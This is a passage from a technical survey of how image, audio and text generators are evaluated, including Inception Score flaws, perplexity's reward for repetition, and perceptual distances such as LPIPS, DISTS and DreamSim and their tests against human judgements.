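The formula doesn't use real images. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) points out that the score therefore ignores the class proportions of the real data. If 90% of the real images show dogs and 10% show cats, a perfect generator scores 1.38 with a perfect classifier, but a generator that wrongly produces equal numbers of each scores 2.

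Salimans and colleagues had some evidence from viewers that generated images with high Inception Scores look somewhat more real. In a real-or-fake test with small images in the style of CIFAR-10, viewers answered correctly 78.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score. They still recommended the score only as a "rough guide" and warned against optimising it directly.

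Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, found that the score depends on details of the classifier unrelated to the images. Two versions of Inception-v3, with accuracies of 77.2% and 77.7% on ImageNet, gave the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9. A gap of that size could easily be mistaken for an improvement from one generator to the next.

They also objected to the common practice of using an ImageNet classifier on other kinds of images. For CIFAR-10, which contains real photographs of animals and vehicles, the classifier's most frequent predictions included "moving van", "fox squirrel" and "milk can". The average entropy of its per-image predictions was 4.66 bits for CIFAR-10, closer to the 6.51 bits for random pixels than to the 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs.

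Finally, Barratt and Sharma built pictures to exploit the formula. They adjusted random pixels until the network was nearly certain of a chosen class, and went through the classes in turn. The resulting pictures did not look like natural images, but they scored 986, while real ImageNet photographs scored about 64 to 66.

### The Inception Score for spoken digits

Speech researchers have adapted the score by replacing the image classifier with one that recognises short spoken words. Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, trained a classifier on one-second recordings of the digits zero to nine, so the maximum score is 10. Real test recordings scored about 8. Of their two generators, SpecGAN scored 6.0 and WaveGAN 4.7, but listeners preferred WaveGAN for sound quality and variety of speakers.

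The disagreement is understandable because the score depends only on which digit the classifier recognises. A generator that produced one clear but robotic recording of each digit could get a perfect score without any variety of speakers. SpecGAN may also have had an unfair advantage because it generates spectrograms, which chart the energy at each pitch over time, and the classifier takes the same kind of chart as input. Donahue and colleagues knew that one example per class would earn a high score, so they also measured how much the generated recordings differed from one another and from the training data.

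Makarov and Gerkmann (2026) still used the Inception Score for spoken digits in *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation*. They used a classifier to steer each recording towards a requested digit during generation. Steering raised the Inception Score from 7.82 to 8.65 and the predicted MOS from 3.10 to 3.26, but worsened the Fréchet Audio Distance, an audio counterpart of FID, from 0.84 to 1.02. Steering towards a digit makes the output easier to classify, so a higher Inception Score is almost guaranteed, even though the scoring classifier was a different network. Makarov and Gerkmann reported the other two measures because the Inception Score is tied to one particular classifier.

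### When uncertainty does not mean poor quality

Ravuri and colleagues argue that prediction entropy can measure speech quality. A self-supervised model trained on natural speech learns which sounds are likely in each context. Noise and synthesis errors make the sounds harder to identify, so the model spreads its probability over more candidates. High entropy should therefore indicate poor audio, and they found a moderate correlation between entropy and listeners' ratings of English speech.

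The argument works if damage is the main cause of uncertainty and reliably produces it, but neither condition always holds. Barratt and Sharma show how a classifier can be confident about bad input, using two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 2. The best possible classifier gives the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) at point x. At x = 1, the centre of that class, the probability is only 0.73. At x = 10, more than six standard deviations from the centre, it is above 0.9999. Such a point is more likely to come from the second class than the first, but the classifier's output cannot show that it resembles neither. A speech model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of sounds could be just as confident about a buzz that resembles one of them slightly more than the rest.

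Good input can also produce high entropy. ImageNet has separate classes for several breeds of cat, so a classifier may assign nearly all its probability to cats but split it among the breeds. With five equally likely breeds, the entropy is 1.61 nats, higher than for the uniform four-outcome prediction. An unfamiliar accent or language could have a similar effect on a speech model. Even in perfect speech, several words can plausibly follow a pause, and a listener would not rate the recording lower for that.

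### The reward for repetition

Cross-entropy has a further weakness, which Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, analyse for text. Generative perplexity is the perplexity that a fixed language model assigns to a generator's output, and many researchers treat a low value as a sign of good writing. Let G be the generator's distribution over whole passages and R the language model's. Then the average of −ln R(x) over the generator's passages is

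H(G) + KL(G ‖ R).

The first term measures the variety of the generator's output, and the second measures how far that output departs from the language model. A generator can therefore improve its score by becoming less varied. A generator that always produces the passage to which R gives the highest probability gets the lowest possible score, because an average can never be lower than the smallest value in it. This problem does not arise when researchers test language models on a fixed collection of human writing, because the variety of the text is then the same for every model.

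The sequence with the lowest perplexity can be unlike typical output. In the simple model in the first table, the most probable sequence of 100 tokens is A repeated 100 times, with a perplexity of 1.43. A generator that matched the model's probabilities exactly would have a perplexity of 2.56 on average, and would produce that sequence about three times in 10¹⁶ attempts.

Franca and Tong built untrained generators that exploit this. One lists the 64 most common tokens of a text collection in order of frequency and then repeats the list. The resulting text had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human writing from that collection. The language model probably predicted the second copy of the list almost perfectly. If it predicted that copy perfectly, a perplexity of about 860 on the first copy would give the overall figure.

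Researchers often report token-frequency entropy as a safeguard against repetitive text. It measures only how varied the tokens are within a passage, so it cannot detect when all the passages are identical. A version of the generator that cycles through 400 tokens produced the same meaningless list in every passage, yet it had a perplexity of 19.6 on web text and a token-frequency entropy of 5.93 nats, higher than the 5.48 of human writing.

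Perplexity matched human judgement better among trained generators. Nine people made 300 comparisons of short extracts from 12 of these generators, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the ranking by generative perplexity. The clearest exception was a generator that had the best perplexity of the 12 but ranked ninth with the human judges. Its passages were unusually similar to one another.

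The experiments concern text, but the same weakness affects speech scores whenever researchers calculate them from a transcript. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026), for example, transcribes generated speech and calculates the perplexity of the words. The transcript also leaves out the voice, so this score cannot reflect how natural the speech sounds. The same decomposition applies to SpeechLMScore, which uses the probabilities a speech model assigns to a recording's tokens. A steady hum or long silence might score well because each moment is easy to predict from the one before.

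### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Some image generators can calculate the probability density, or likelihood, of a picture. We might expect pictures like those in the training data to have a higher likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generator called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of a picture's likelihood divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower score means a more likely picture.

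| Pictures given to Glow | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 3.39 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |
| Pictures of a single uniform colour | 0.59 |

Glow gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data, and it gave images of a single plain colour the highest likelihood of all. Two other kinds of generator also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than their training data. Training five copies of Glow and averaging their likelihoods did not correct this.

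A normal distribution shows how a model can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than its training data. A model that has correctly learned a standard normal gives the value x a log density of −0.92 − x²/2. Its training data have a variance of 1, so their average log density is −1.42. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have a higher average, −1.04, because they lie closer to the peak. The house numbers also have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of either collection by moving its pixels towards mid-grey. Using likelihood as a quality score would therefore reward washed-out pictures.

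Comparing two versions of the same picture removes much of this effect. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators, using their prediction errors as an approximate measure of a picture's improbability. Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth upside down in photographs of faces, and made the shadows, reflections or lighting inconsistent in computer-made scenes. Observers rated the naturalness of the original and altered versions from 1 to 5.

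The error on a single picture correlated only weakly with its rating, with median correlations across the generators between −0.20 and 0.24. The increase in error from the original to the altered version correlated more strongly with the loss of naturalness. The median correlation was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes, and the best generators reached 0.84 and 0.64. Both versions show the same content, so subtracting one error from the other cancels most of the effect of how plain or busy the picture is. Like LPIPS, this method works only when there is an original.

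## Human comparisons of image pairs

Pairwise distances such as LPIPS are the easiest proxy measures to test against human judgement, because people can do the same task. Viewers see an original image and two altered versions, and must choose the version more similar to the original. The experimenter then only has to count how often they choose the one with the smaller measured distance.

### How LPIPS works

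LPIPS compares the features of two images at several layers of an encoder, often AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Each layer covers the picture with a grid of positions and gives several numbers at each position, one per channel. A channel is a detector for one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Zhang and colleagues calculate the distance as follows:

1. Put both images through the encoder and keep the features from five layers.
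2. At each position, treat the channel values as a vector and divide it by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vector from the other's at the same position.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in the layer.
6. Add up the averages of the five layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) · Σ_p ‖ w_l ⊙ (y_lp − z_lp) ‖²,

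where l is the layer, p the position, H_l and W_l the height and width of the grid, and y_lp and z_lp the normalised vectors of the two images. The weights of the layer are w_l, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with values of 3 and 4 for the original and 4 and 3 for the altered version. Dividing each pair by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both channels differ by 0.2, so with weights of 1 the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Halving the second weight reduces the distance to 0.05. If the altered version had values of 6 and 8, the distance would be zero, because step 2 removes the overall strength of the response and keeps only the mix of patterns.

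Only the weights come from human judgements. The AlexNet version has 1,152 weights, one per channel. During training, a small extra network uses the two distances in a comparison to predict how people voted, and the software adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. It also resets negative weights to zero, because a negative weight could make two images count as more alike when they differ more in some feature. About half of the weights ended up at zero, with the share ranging from 80% in the first layer to 28% in the fifth.

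### The first large experiment

To train and test LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. They used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels so that viewers would focus more on blur, noise and texture than on what the picture showed. The dataset includes 20 ordinary distortions, such as noise, compression, warping and colour shifts, and 308 combinations of these. Another 96 distortions came from small neural networks that imitated the typical flaws of image software. A further test set contained the output of real programs that enlarge pictures, add colour to them, sharpen blurred video or create in-between video frames.

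Online workers took about three seconds per judgement. Two people judged each training example and five judged each test example. A measure's score on each example is the share of people whose answer matched the measure's.

The typical person's score of 73.9% overstates how well one person predicts another, because each person's own vote is among the five. Counting only the other four votes lowers the score in a 4-to-1 split from 0.68 to 0.60 and the overall figure to about 67%. A simulation in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) found that always matching the majority would score about 80%. The useful range is therefore from 50%, for guessing, to about 80%, so small differences matter more than they seem to.

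| Measure | Ordinary distortions | Distortions by small networks | Real programs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| FSIM | 61.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet features | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet features with learned weights) | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
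| AlexNet with every layer retrained on the judgements | 77.7 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Typical person | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

SSIM and FSIM, older measures that compare local pixel properties such as contrast and edges, did little better than plain pixel differences. The features of three classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% without any human data. An untrained network was barely better than the older measures, so the encoder's training matters more than its architecture.

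The advantage of classifier features varies with the images tested. AlexNet led FSIM by 9 points on ordinary distortions but by only 4 on the output of real programs. Part of the larger lead probably comes from warped and shifted patches, which SSIM and FSIM were not designed to handle. On TID2013, an older collection of rated images, FSIM was the best measure and AlexNet came close.

Learning the weights improved the score by about one point overall and by 0.3 on real programs. Retraining every layer of AlexNet helped more with the kinds of distortion in the training data, but lowered the score on real programs below the original classifier's. The other two encoders, VGG and SqueezeNet, improved on real programs after full retraining, though slightly less than when only the weights were learned. More training on human judgements can therefore improve a network's score on the distortions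 it was trained on without improving it on new ones.

The less subjective same-or-different test ordered the measures in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores.

### Better classifiers can make worse measures

Among the networks Zhang and colleagues compared, those with better features for classification also tended to agree better with viewers (correlation 0.64). This suggests replacing AlexNet with a modern classifier. Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on the BAPPS patches with 722 classifiers they had trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

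Agreement with viewers first rose with classification accuracy, then fell. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of the small photographs correctly and scored 68.5% on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2%. Within the ResNet family, a 6-layer network scored 69.1% and a 200-layer network scored 67.6%. Beyond the peak, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.84.

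Stopping the training early had a similar effect. A 50-layer ResNet scored 68.2% after full training but 69.7% when Kumar and colleagues stopped after the first few passes through the data. Scores showed the same rise and fall when they varied the network's width, its depth and the penalty on large weights, but not when they varied dropout or label smoothing, two other common training settings. Their best network had 6 layers. They stopped its training early and compared features averaged over the whole patch. It scored 70.2%, as high as the best of Zhang and colleagues' networks, which had learned directly from human judgements.

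Learning LPIPS-style weights on top of the features narrowed the gap between the 6-layer and 200-layer networks from 1.5 points to 0.8. Kumar and colleagues also tested several explanations for the decline, but none fully accounted for it. The decline is small, about two points between good and poor choices, and it concerns tiny patches with low-level damage. Still, upgrading the encoder does not necessarily improve the measure.

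### Restored images with invented detail

Programs that enlarge or clean up photographs must fill in missing detail. Older ones produce blurred results. Since about 2017, many have used adversarial training, which trains a second network to distinguish the program's output from real photographs and trains the program to produce output that the second network classifies as real. Such a program may draw sharp, convincing fur whose hairs do not match those of the animal. The picture looks good but differs from the original at nearly every pixel.

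Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) built the *PIPAL* dataset to test measures on such output. They took 250 patches of 288 by 288 pixels, mainly of textures that are hard to restore, and made 116 altered versions of each, about 29,000 images in total. Nineteen of the restoration programs used adversarial training. Viewers made 1.13 million choices between pairs of images.

To turn these choices into a score for each image, Gu and colleagues used the Elo system from chess. Every image starts at 1,400 points. The expected probability that a viewer picks image A over image B is

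P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the current scores. After each choice, the winner gains 16 × (1 − its expected probability) and the loser drops by the same amount. If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,600, A's expected probability is 0.36. If A wins anyway, it rises to about 1,510 and B falls to about 1,590. An unsurprising result changes the scores less, so *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020), a longer account of the dataset, describes deliberately matching images with similar scores.

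The table shows rank correlations between the Elo scores and five measures, with the signs of the distances reversed so that higher is always better. PSNR is a logarithmic version of the pixel difference, and PieAPP is a network trained from the start on human preferences.

| Type of image | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (AlexNet) | LPIPS (VGG) | PieAPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distortions | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
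| Noise removal | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Enlargement, older methods | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Enlargement, networks trained to reduce pixel error | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Enlargement, adversarial networks | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Every measure in the table did markedly worse on enlargements from adversarial networks than on those from other networks. LPIPS's correlation fell less than SSIM's, but at 0.49 it is too weak for choosing reliably between two good programs. LPIPS's results also depended on the encoder. It did better with VGG than with AlexNet on three of the five types, but much worse on ordinary distortions.

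A narrower range of quality among the adversarial enlargements might explain part of the drop, but it cannot easily explain why the order of the measures changed. On networks trained to reduce pixel error, IFC, which measures how much information about the original survives, was the best of the 23 measures tested, with a correlation of 0.82. On adversarial networks, its correlation fell to 0.32, below SSIM's. Gu and colleagues suspect that the measures are too sensitive to small displacements, and they improved results on adversarial output by changing how the encoder shrinks its grids.

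### Tolerance for resampled texture

Grass shows most clearly why comparing images position by position can fail. Two photographs of neighbouring parts of a lawn look equally good, but the blades of grass are in different places. *Image Quality Assessment* (2020) uses such a pair, together with a copy of the first photograph damaged by JPEG compression. Contrary to human judgement, LPIPS, SSIM and PieAPP all rated the damaged copy better than the intact photograph of neighbouring grass.

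The remedy proposed there is DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), which compares summaries of each channel over the whole image. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes it as

DISTS = 1 − Σ (α·t + β·s),

where the sum runs over all channels of all layers. The texture term t is 1 when the channel has the same average in both images. The structure term s is 1 when the channel's values also rise and fall in the same places. The weights α and β are learned, and all of them together add up to 1.

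Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 0, 0 at four positions in one image and 1, 0, 1, 0 in the other. The averages are equal, so t is 1. The values are uncorrelated across positions, so s is 0. If α is large and β is small for this channel, DISTS gives the two images a low distance on it. A calculation like that of LPIPS would find a difference at two of the four positions. DISTS learns its weights both to match human ratings and to give low distances between different samples of the same texture. It also includes the image's pixels as an extra layer, so two different images cannot have exactly the same features.

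The change helped with newly generated texture. On PIPAL's adversarial enlargements, DISTS had a rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.49 for LPIPS, and equalled PieAPP. LPIPS did better on conventional damage. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, report correlations on TID2013 of 0.794 for DISTS and 0.838 for LPIPS. On KADID-10k, a larger collection of the same kind, the figures were 0.867 and 0.883. Tolerating moved texture seems to make DISTS slightly less precise when nothing in the picture has moved.

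### Whole pictures

Fu and colleagues studied how viewers judge whole pictures that differ in pose, layout or the number of objects. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to make 100,000 groups of three images. Each group came from a single prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. Viewers decided which of two images was more similar to the third.

To collect judgements that everyone shared, the researchers repeated the test in ten rounds and dropped a group as soon as anyone disagreed. They kept 20,019 groups, with about seven unanimous votes each, and named the collection NIGHTS. Because of this selection, a measure can score 100% on NIGHTS, but not on BAPPS, where people often disagree.

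| Measure | Agreement with viewers on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| DISTS | 86.0% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

DINO is a self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2. Its features were not trained on human judgements, yet their error rate was about a third that of LPIPS. This does not contradict the finding about classifiers, because DINO learned without labels and the pictures differ in content as well as texture.

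DreamSim joins the features of DINO, CLIP and an open-source version of CLIP into one vector per image. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Fu and colleagues then tuned the encoders with small additions, about 0.67% of their parameters, so that the image that viewers had chosen was closer by a margin of at least 0.05 as often as possible. Without this tuning, the combined features scored 90.8%.

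To find out which properties DreamSim depends on, the researchers replaced parts of the pictures with noise. Its output changed more when they replaced the foreground than when they replaced the background. LPIPS depended more on overall colours and less on objects than DreamSim did. In a search for similar photographs, LPIPS often returned pictures with the same background colour.

The 96.2% applies only to comparisons on which everyone agrees, and keeping only those removed 80% of the original groups. DreamSim also loses its advantage over LPIPS when images have simple damage. Its correlations were 0.814 on TID2013 and 0.868 on KADID-10k, both slightly below those of LPIPS. Tuning on NIGHTS reduced agreement with people on THINGS, a collection of judgements about what kinds of object belong together.

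### Measures from 2025 and 2026

In *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) try to make the measure easier to understand. They object that classifiers learn to ignore many changes that do not affect the category, and that nobody knows exactly which. They instead train a network on copies of images that have been shifted, rotated, resized and recoloured so slightly that people can barely see the difference. The network receives an image and predicts a normal distribution of harmless variants, and the score is the log probability of the second image under this distribution. The score has four parts, three for brightness at different scales and one for colour, with weights learned from human choices.

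Suppose the predicted distribution for two neighbouring pixels allows a variance of 25 when both brighten together but only 1 when one brightens and the other darkens. Raising both by 5 reduces the log probability by 1. Raising one and lowering the other by 5 reduces the log probability by 25, although the pixel errors are the same size. Because the calculation is in terms of pixels, a developer can map the differences that lowered the score. Seidler and colleagues tested SUSS on BAPPS, PIPAL and other datasets, and report close agreement with viewers. Some versions of SUSS are also trained on the training data of the dataset they are tested on, so a fair comparison with ordinary LPIPS has to treat those versions separately.

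Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, argue that a single distance is not enough to measure similarity, because two pictures may be alike in shape but different in colour. They collected about a million votes on groups of three generated pictures. For each group, viewers picked the odd one out once overall and once for each of several aspects, such as lighting, pose or background. The researchers used these votes to train TPIPS, a measure built on a vision-language model. It takes two images and a written aspect and returns a similarity score.

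A second set of votes covers the output of 17 image programs. Viewers saw a reference and two results, and chose the result closer to the reference in a given aspect. The table shows the percentage agreement with the viewers' choices. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general-purpose models, rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10.

| Test | LPIPS | DreamSim | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | TPIPS |
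|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out of three, by aspect | 46.2 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 58.4 | 64.7 |
| Edited photographs | 62.2 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| People placed on new backgrounds | 69.4 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.6 |
| Scenes from new camera positions | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 96.6 |
| 3D models made from one photograph | 65.9 | 75.8 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 81.2 |

Guessing would score 33% in the first row and 50% in the others. LPIPS and DreamSim are at a disadvantage in every row because they give the same answer whichever aspect of the images viewers are asked to compare. When viewers judged overall similarity, LPIPS scored 53.9% on the odd-one-out test, DreamSim 65.1% and a faster version of TPIPS 66.5%. The disadvantage therefore explains most of the gap between DreamSim and TPIPS, but it does not explain why LPIPS scores poorly on overall similarity.

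LPIPS was as good as any newer measure at judging scenes from new camera positions. In this test, the program reconstructs a scene from photographs and then reproduces a photograph it has not seen, from the exact same position. The objects are in the right places, so the differences are mostly in sharpness and texture. In the test with 3D models, the camera angle varied between programs, and LPIPS scored 15 points lower than TPIPS.

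The general-purpose models improved when Wang and colleagues showed them all three images at once. GPT-5.4 scored 78.6% on people with new backgrounds, which was better than TPIPS, and 77.9% over the four tests of image programs, where TPIPS scored 79.3%. However, this format gives only a choice, not a distance that a developer could average over a test set. TPIPS has about 8 billion parameters and takes far more computation to run than LPIPS.

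LPIPS still performs about as well as newer measures on the older benchmarks. On BAPPS, Wang and colleagues measured 68.4% for LPIPS, 68.3% for DreamSim and 67.3% for TPIPS. On NIGHTS, they measured 76.4% for LPIPS, almost 6 points more than Fu and colleagues did, probably because of a different encoder or image size. Such a large difference is a good reason for papers to state which version of LPIPS they used.

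### Similarity and realism

In these comparisons, the best possible output is an exact copy of the original. This suits compression and scene reconstruction, where a copy is the goal. In image editing, a program that returns the photograph unchanged gets a perfect LPIPS of zero even though it has failed at its task. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they assembled their editing test, and they removed cases in which viewers chose the same result for every aspect, because usually one program had barely changed the picture. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) still reports LPIPS, but as a measure of how much of the source image the edit preserves.

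The image closer to the original can also be the less realistic one. A portrait with one slightly smeared eye may score as closer to the original on LPIPS than a flawless photograph of the same person taken a second later with the head turned. A viewer asked which picture is real would easily choose the photograph. High agreement on BAPPS or NIGHTS is no evidence about realism, because the viewers in those studies were not asked which image looked real.

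Scoring an image without comparing it to the original does not solve the problem by itself. Gu and colleagues tested three measures that work this way. On enlargements by networks trained to reduce pixel error, two of them matched viewers' choices fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.71. On enlargements by adversarially trained networks, all three correlations were between 0.01 and 0.06, so the measures could not distinguish convincing invented detail from unconvincing detail.

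Lehman Pavasovic, Vallaeys and colleagues (2026) later used PIPAL to check set distances as well. In *WaiT for the Signal*, they report that FID and two variants more sensitive to fine detail agree with the human preferences in PIPAL. But every image in PIPAL is an altered version of a real photograph, with the right objects in roughly the right places. A generator that works without a source photograph can also produce a hand with six fingers, and the PIPAL ratings contain hardly any information about how viewers would judge such errors.

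## Explanations of why classifier features match perception

AlexNet was trained only to classify objects, yet distances between its features match viewers' choices better than formulas designed to measure image quality do. Several competing explanations lead to different predictions about which encoders should work and which visible flaws a measure will miss, so experiments can partly distinguish between them.

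### Features that are useful in general

Zhang and colleagues argue that the ability to judge similarity comes from learning to predict important things about the world, and is not a separate ability. A network that has to predict which object a photograph shows, for example, needs features that describe edges, surfaces and shapes. People need similar features, so the distance between two images' features should roughly match how different the images look to people.

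If so, an untrained network should make a poor measure, and it does. More accurate classifiers should also make better measures, but Kumar and colleagues found that this holds only up to a certain level of accuracy.

The explanation also does little to account for cases where features fail to match perception, because it does not define which tasks are useful or which details a useful feature may leave out. Other researchers have looked for a more specific principle and tested it with encoders trained without class labels.

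### Efficient coding

The efficient coding hypothesis, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, holds that the senses have limited capacity and evolved to use most of it on common signals. Suppose an eye has ten response levels for brightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and 80% of what it sees lies between 0 and 20. To use every level equally often, it needs eight levels for that range, each 2.5 units wide, and two for the rest, each 40 units wide. A change of 5 units then shifts the eye's response by two levels in the common range but usually doesn't change it in the rare range.

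Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation Between Statistical Learning and Perceptual Distances*, extend this idea to whole images. For small distortions, they expect that

D(x₁, x₂) / RMSE(x₁, x₂) ≈ p(x₁)ᵏ,

apart from a constant factor. D is the perceived difference between the original x₁ and the distorted version x₂, RMSE is the root mean squared difference between their pixels, p(x₁) is the probability density of the original among natural images, and k is a positive number. A trained network should behave similarly, because training reduces its average error and common images count most in the average. If people and networks are both most sensitive around common images, their distances should agree.

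To test the prediction about networks, Hepburn and colleagues used autoencoders, which compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. On artificial data with known probabilities, the code's sensitivity had a rank correlation of up to 0.90 with probability. On the rated images of TID2013, distances between codes correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 for SSIM. The 0.77 is the best result from several compression levels and is lower than the 0.838 that Fu and colleagues reported for LPIPS, but the autoencoders were trained without class labels or human ratings.

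The evidence about people is weaker. Hepburn and colleagues used two formulas, MS-SSIM (SSIM at several image sizes) and NLPD (a model of early visual processing), instead of measuring viewers' sensitivity around common and rare images. Both formulas were more sensitive around images that a probability model rated as likely, but both score about 63% on BAPPS, no better than plain pixel differences. Probability models also tend to rate plain, low-contrast pictures as likely, and distortions are easier to see in such pictures, just as a scratch is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel. The correlation might therefore reflect how busy a picture is rather than how common it is.

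If a perceptual distance contains information about natural images, it should be able to replace some training data. Hepburn and colleagues trained autoencoders on only random noise and tested them on photographs. The reconstructions had a PSNR of 13.2 decibels when training minimised pixel error, 18.9 with MS-SSIM and 21.2 with NLPD (higher is better). *Data is Overrated* (Namgyal, Hepburn and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with music by treating spectrograms as pictures. The squared error on real music was 0.032 after training with pixel error, 0.023 with MS-SSIM and 0.011 with NLPD. Both formulas evidently contain some information about natural signals. But since they were designed for photographs and also helped with music, that information may be only that neighbouring values tend to be related.

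Efficient coding predicts that a measure will fail on images that are rare in the encoder's training data but familiar to the viewer. An encoder trained on holiday photographs could be insensitive to distortion in an X-ray image that a radiologist would notice at once. Hepburn and colleagues' experiments do not test this prediction.

### Slowness

Two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart differ in sensor noise and tiny movements but show the same objects. According to the slowness principle, perception keeps what persists over such short times and discards the rest. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Fischer and colleagues) combines this principle with efficient coding in a measure called PIM (Perceptual Information Metric).

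They trained PIM on pairs of consecutive frames from YouTube videos. The network separates each frame into coarse and fine detail and produces a probability distribution over ten numbers at each position and scale. If X and Y are the two frames and Z is the code, training raises a lower bound on

I(Z; X, Y) − I(X; Z | Y) − I(Y; Z | X).

The first term is the information the code contains about the two frames together. The subtracted terms are the information it contains about each frame that is not available from the other. Training therefore favours a code that keeps what the frames share. To compare two images, PIM adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their distributions in both directions.

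Bhardwaj and colleagues tested PIM on both BAPPS tasks and trained two altered versions to find out which principle mattered.

| Measure | BAPPS, closer of two images | BAPPS, same or different |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| PIM | 69.1 | 64.4 |
| PIM without explicit compression | 69.0 | 64.1 |
| PIM trained on single frames | 65.2 | 44.8 |

PIM used no labels or ratings, but it equalled LPIPS on one task and beat it on the other. Its ranking of the entries in a 2020 image compression competition was also slightly closer to viewers' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for LPIPS.

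Removing PIM's explicit penalty on unshared information made almost no difference, but removing the frame pairs lowered scores by 4 points on one task and nearly 20 on the other. This suggests that PIM succeeds because of slowness rather than compression. However, the single-frame version only had to learn to tell images apart, which a network can do from a few details, so some of the drop may come from the easier task. The design of the network also matters, since a version with the same small network but no separation into scales scored 64.9 and 51.7.

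If the slowness explanation is right, a good measure should tolerate small movements. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by shifting the reference images in BAPPS by up to five pixels. They assumed that viewers' answers would stay the same and did not collect new ones. A two-pixel shift lowered the same-or-different score by 17.6 points for MS-SSIM, 3.3 for LPIPS and 1.0 for PIM.

In theory, a measure based on slowness will underrate noise, because photographic grain changes completely from one frame to the next but is easy to see in a still picture. PIM scored slightly higher than LPIPS on ordinary distortions, which include noise, so any such weakness is probably mild. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report a separate result for noise.

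### A distance derived from a denoiser

Efficient coding relates viewers' sensitivity to an image's probability, but probability is a single number for each image, so it cannot be used to predict which changes viewers will notice most. For example, slightly brightening a portrait and covering it with speckle can change the pixels by the same total amount, yet the speckle looks much worse.

Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, get this missing information from a denoiser, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones. They calculate their information-estimation metric (IEM) as follows:

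1. Train the denoiser on ImageNet photographs, without labels, at many noise levels.
2. Add the same random noise to the two images being compared.
3. Run the denoiser on both and subtract each result from its clean image. This gives an error for every pixel.
4. Subtract one image's errors from the other's, square the differences and add them up.
5. Repeat from very strong noise to a chosen weakest level, add up the results and take the square root.

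As a formula,

IEM² = ∫₀^Γ E‖e_γ(x₁) − e_γ(x₂)‖² dγ,

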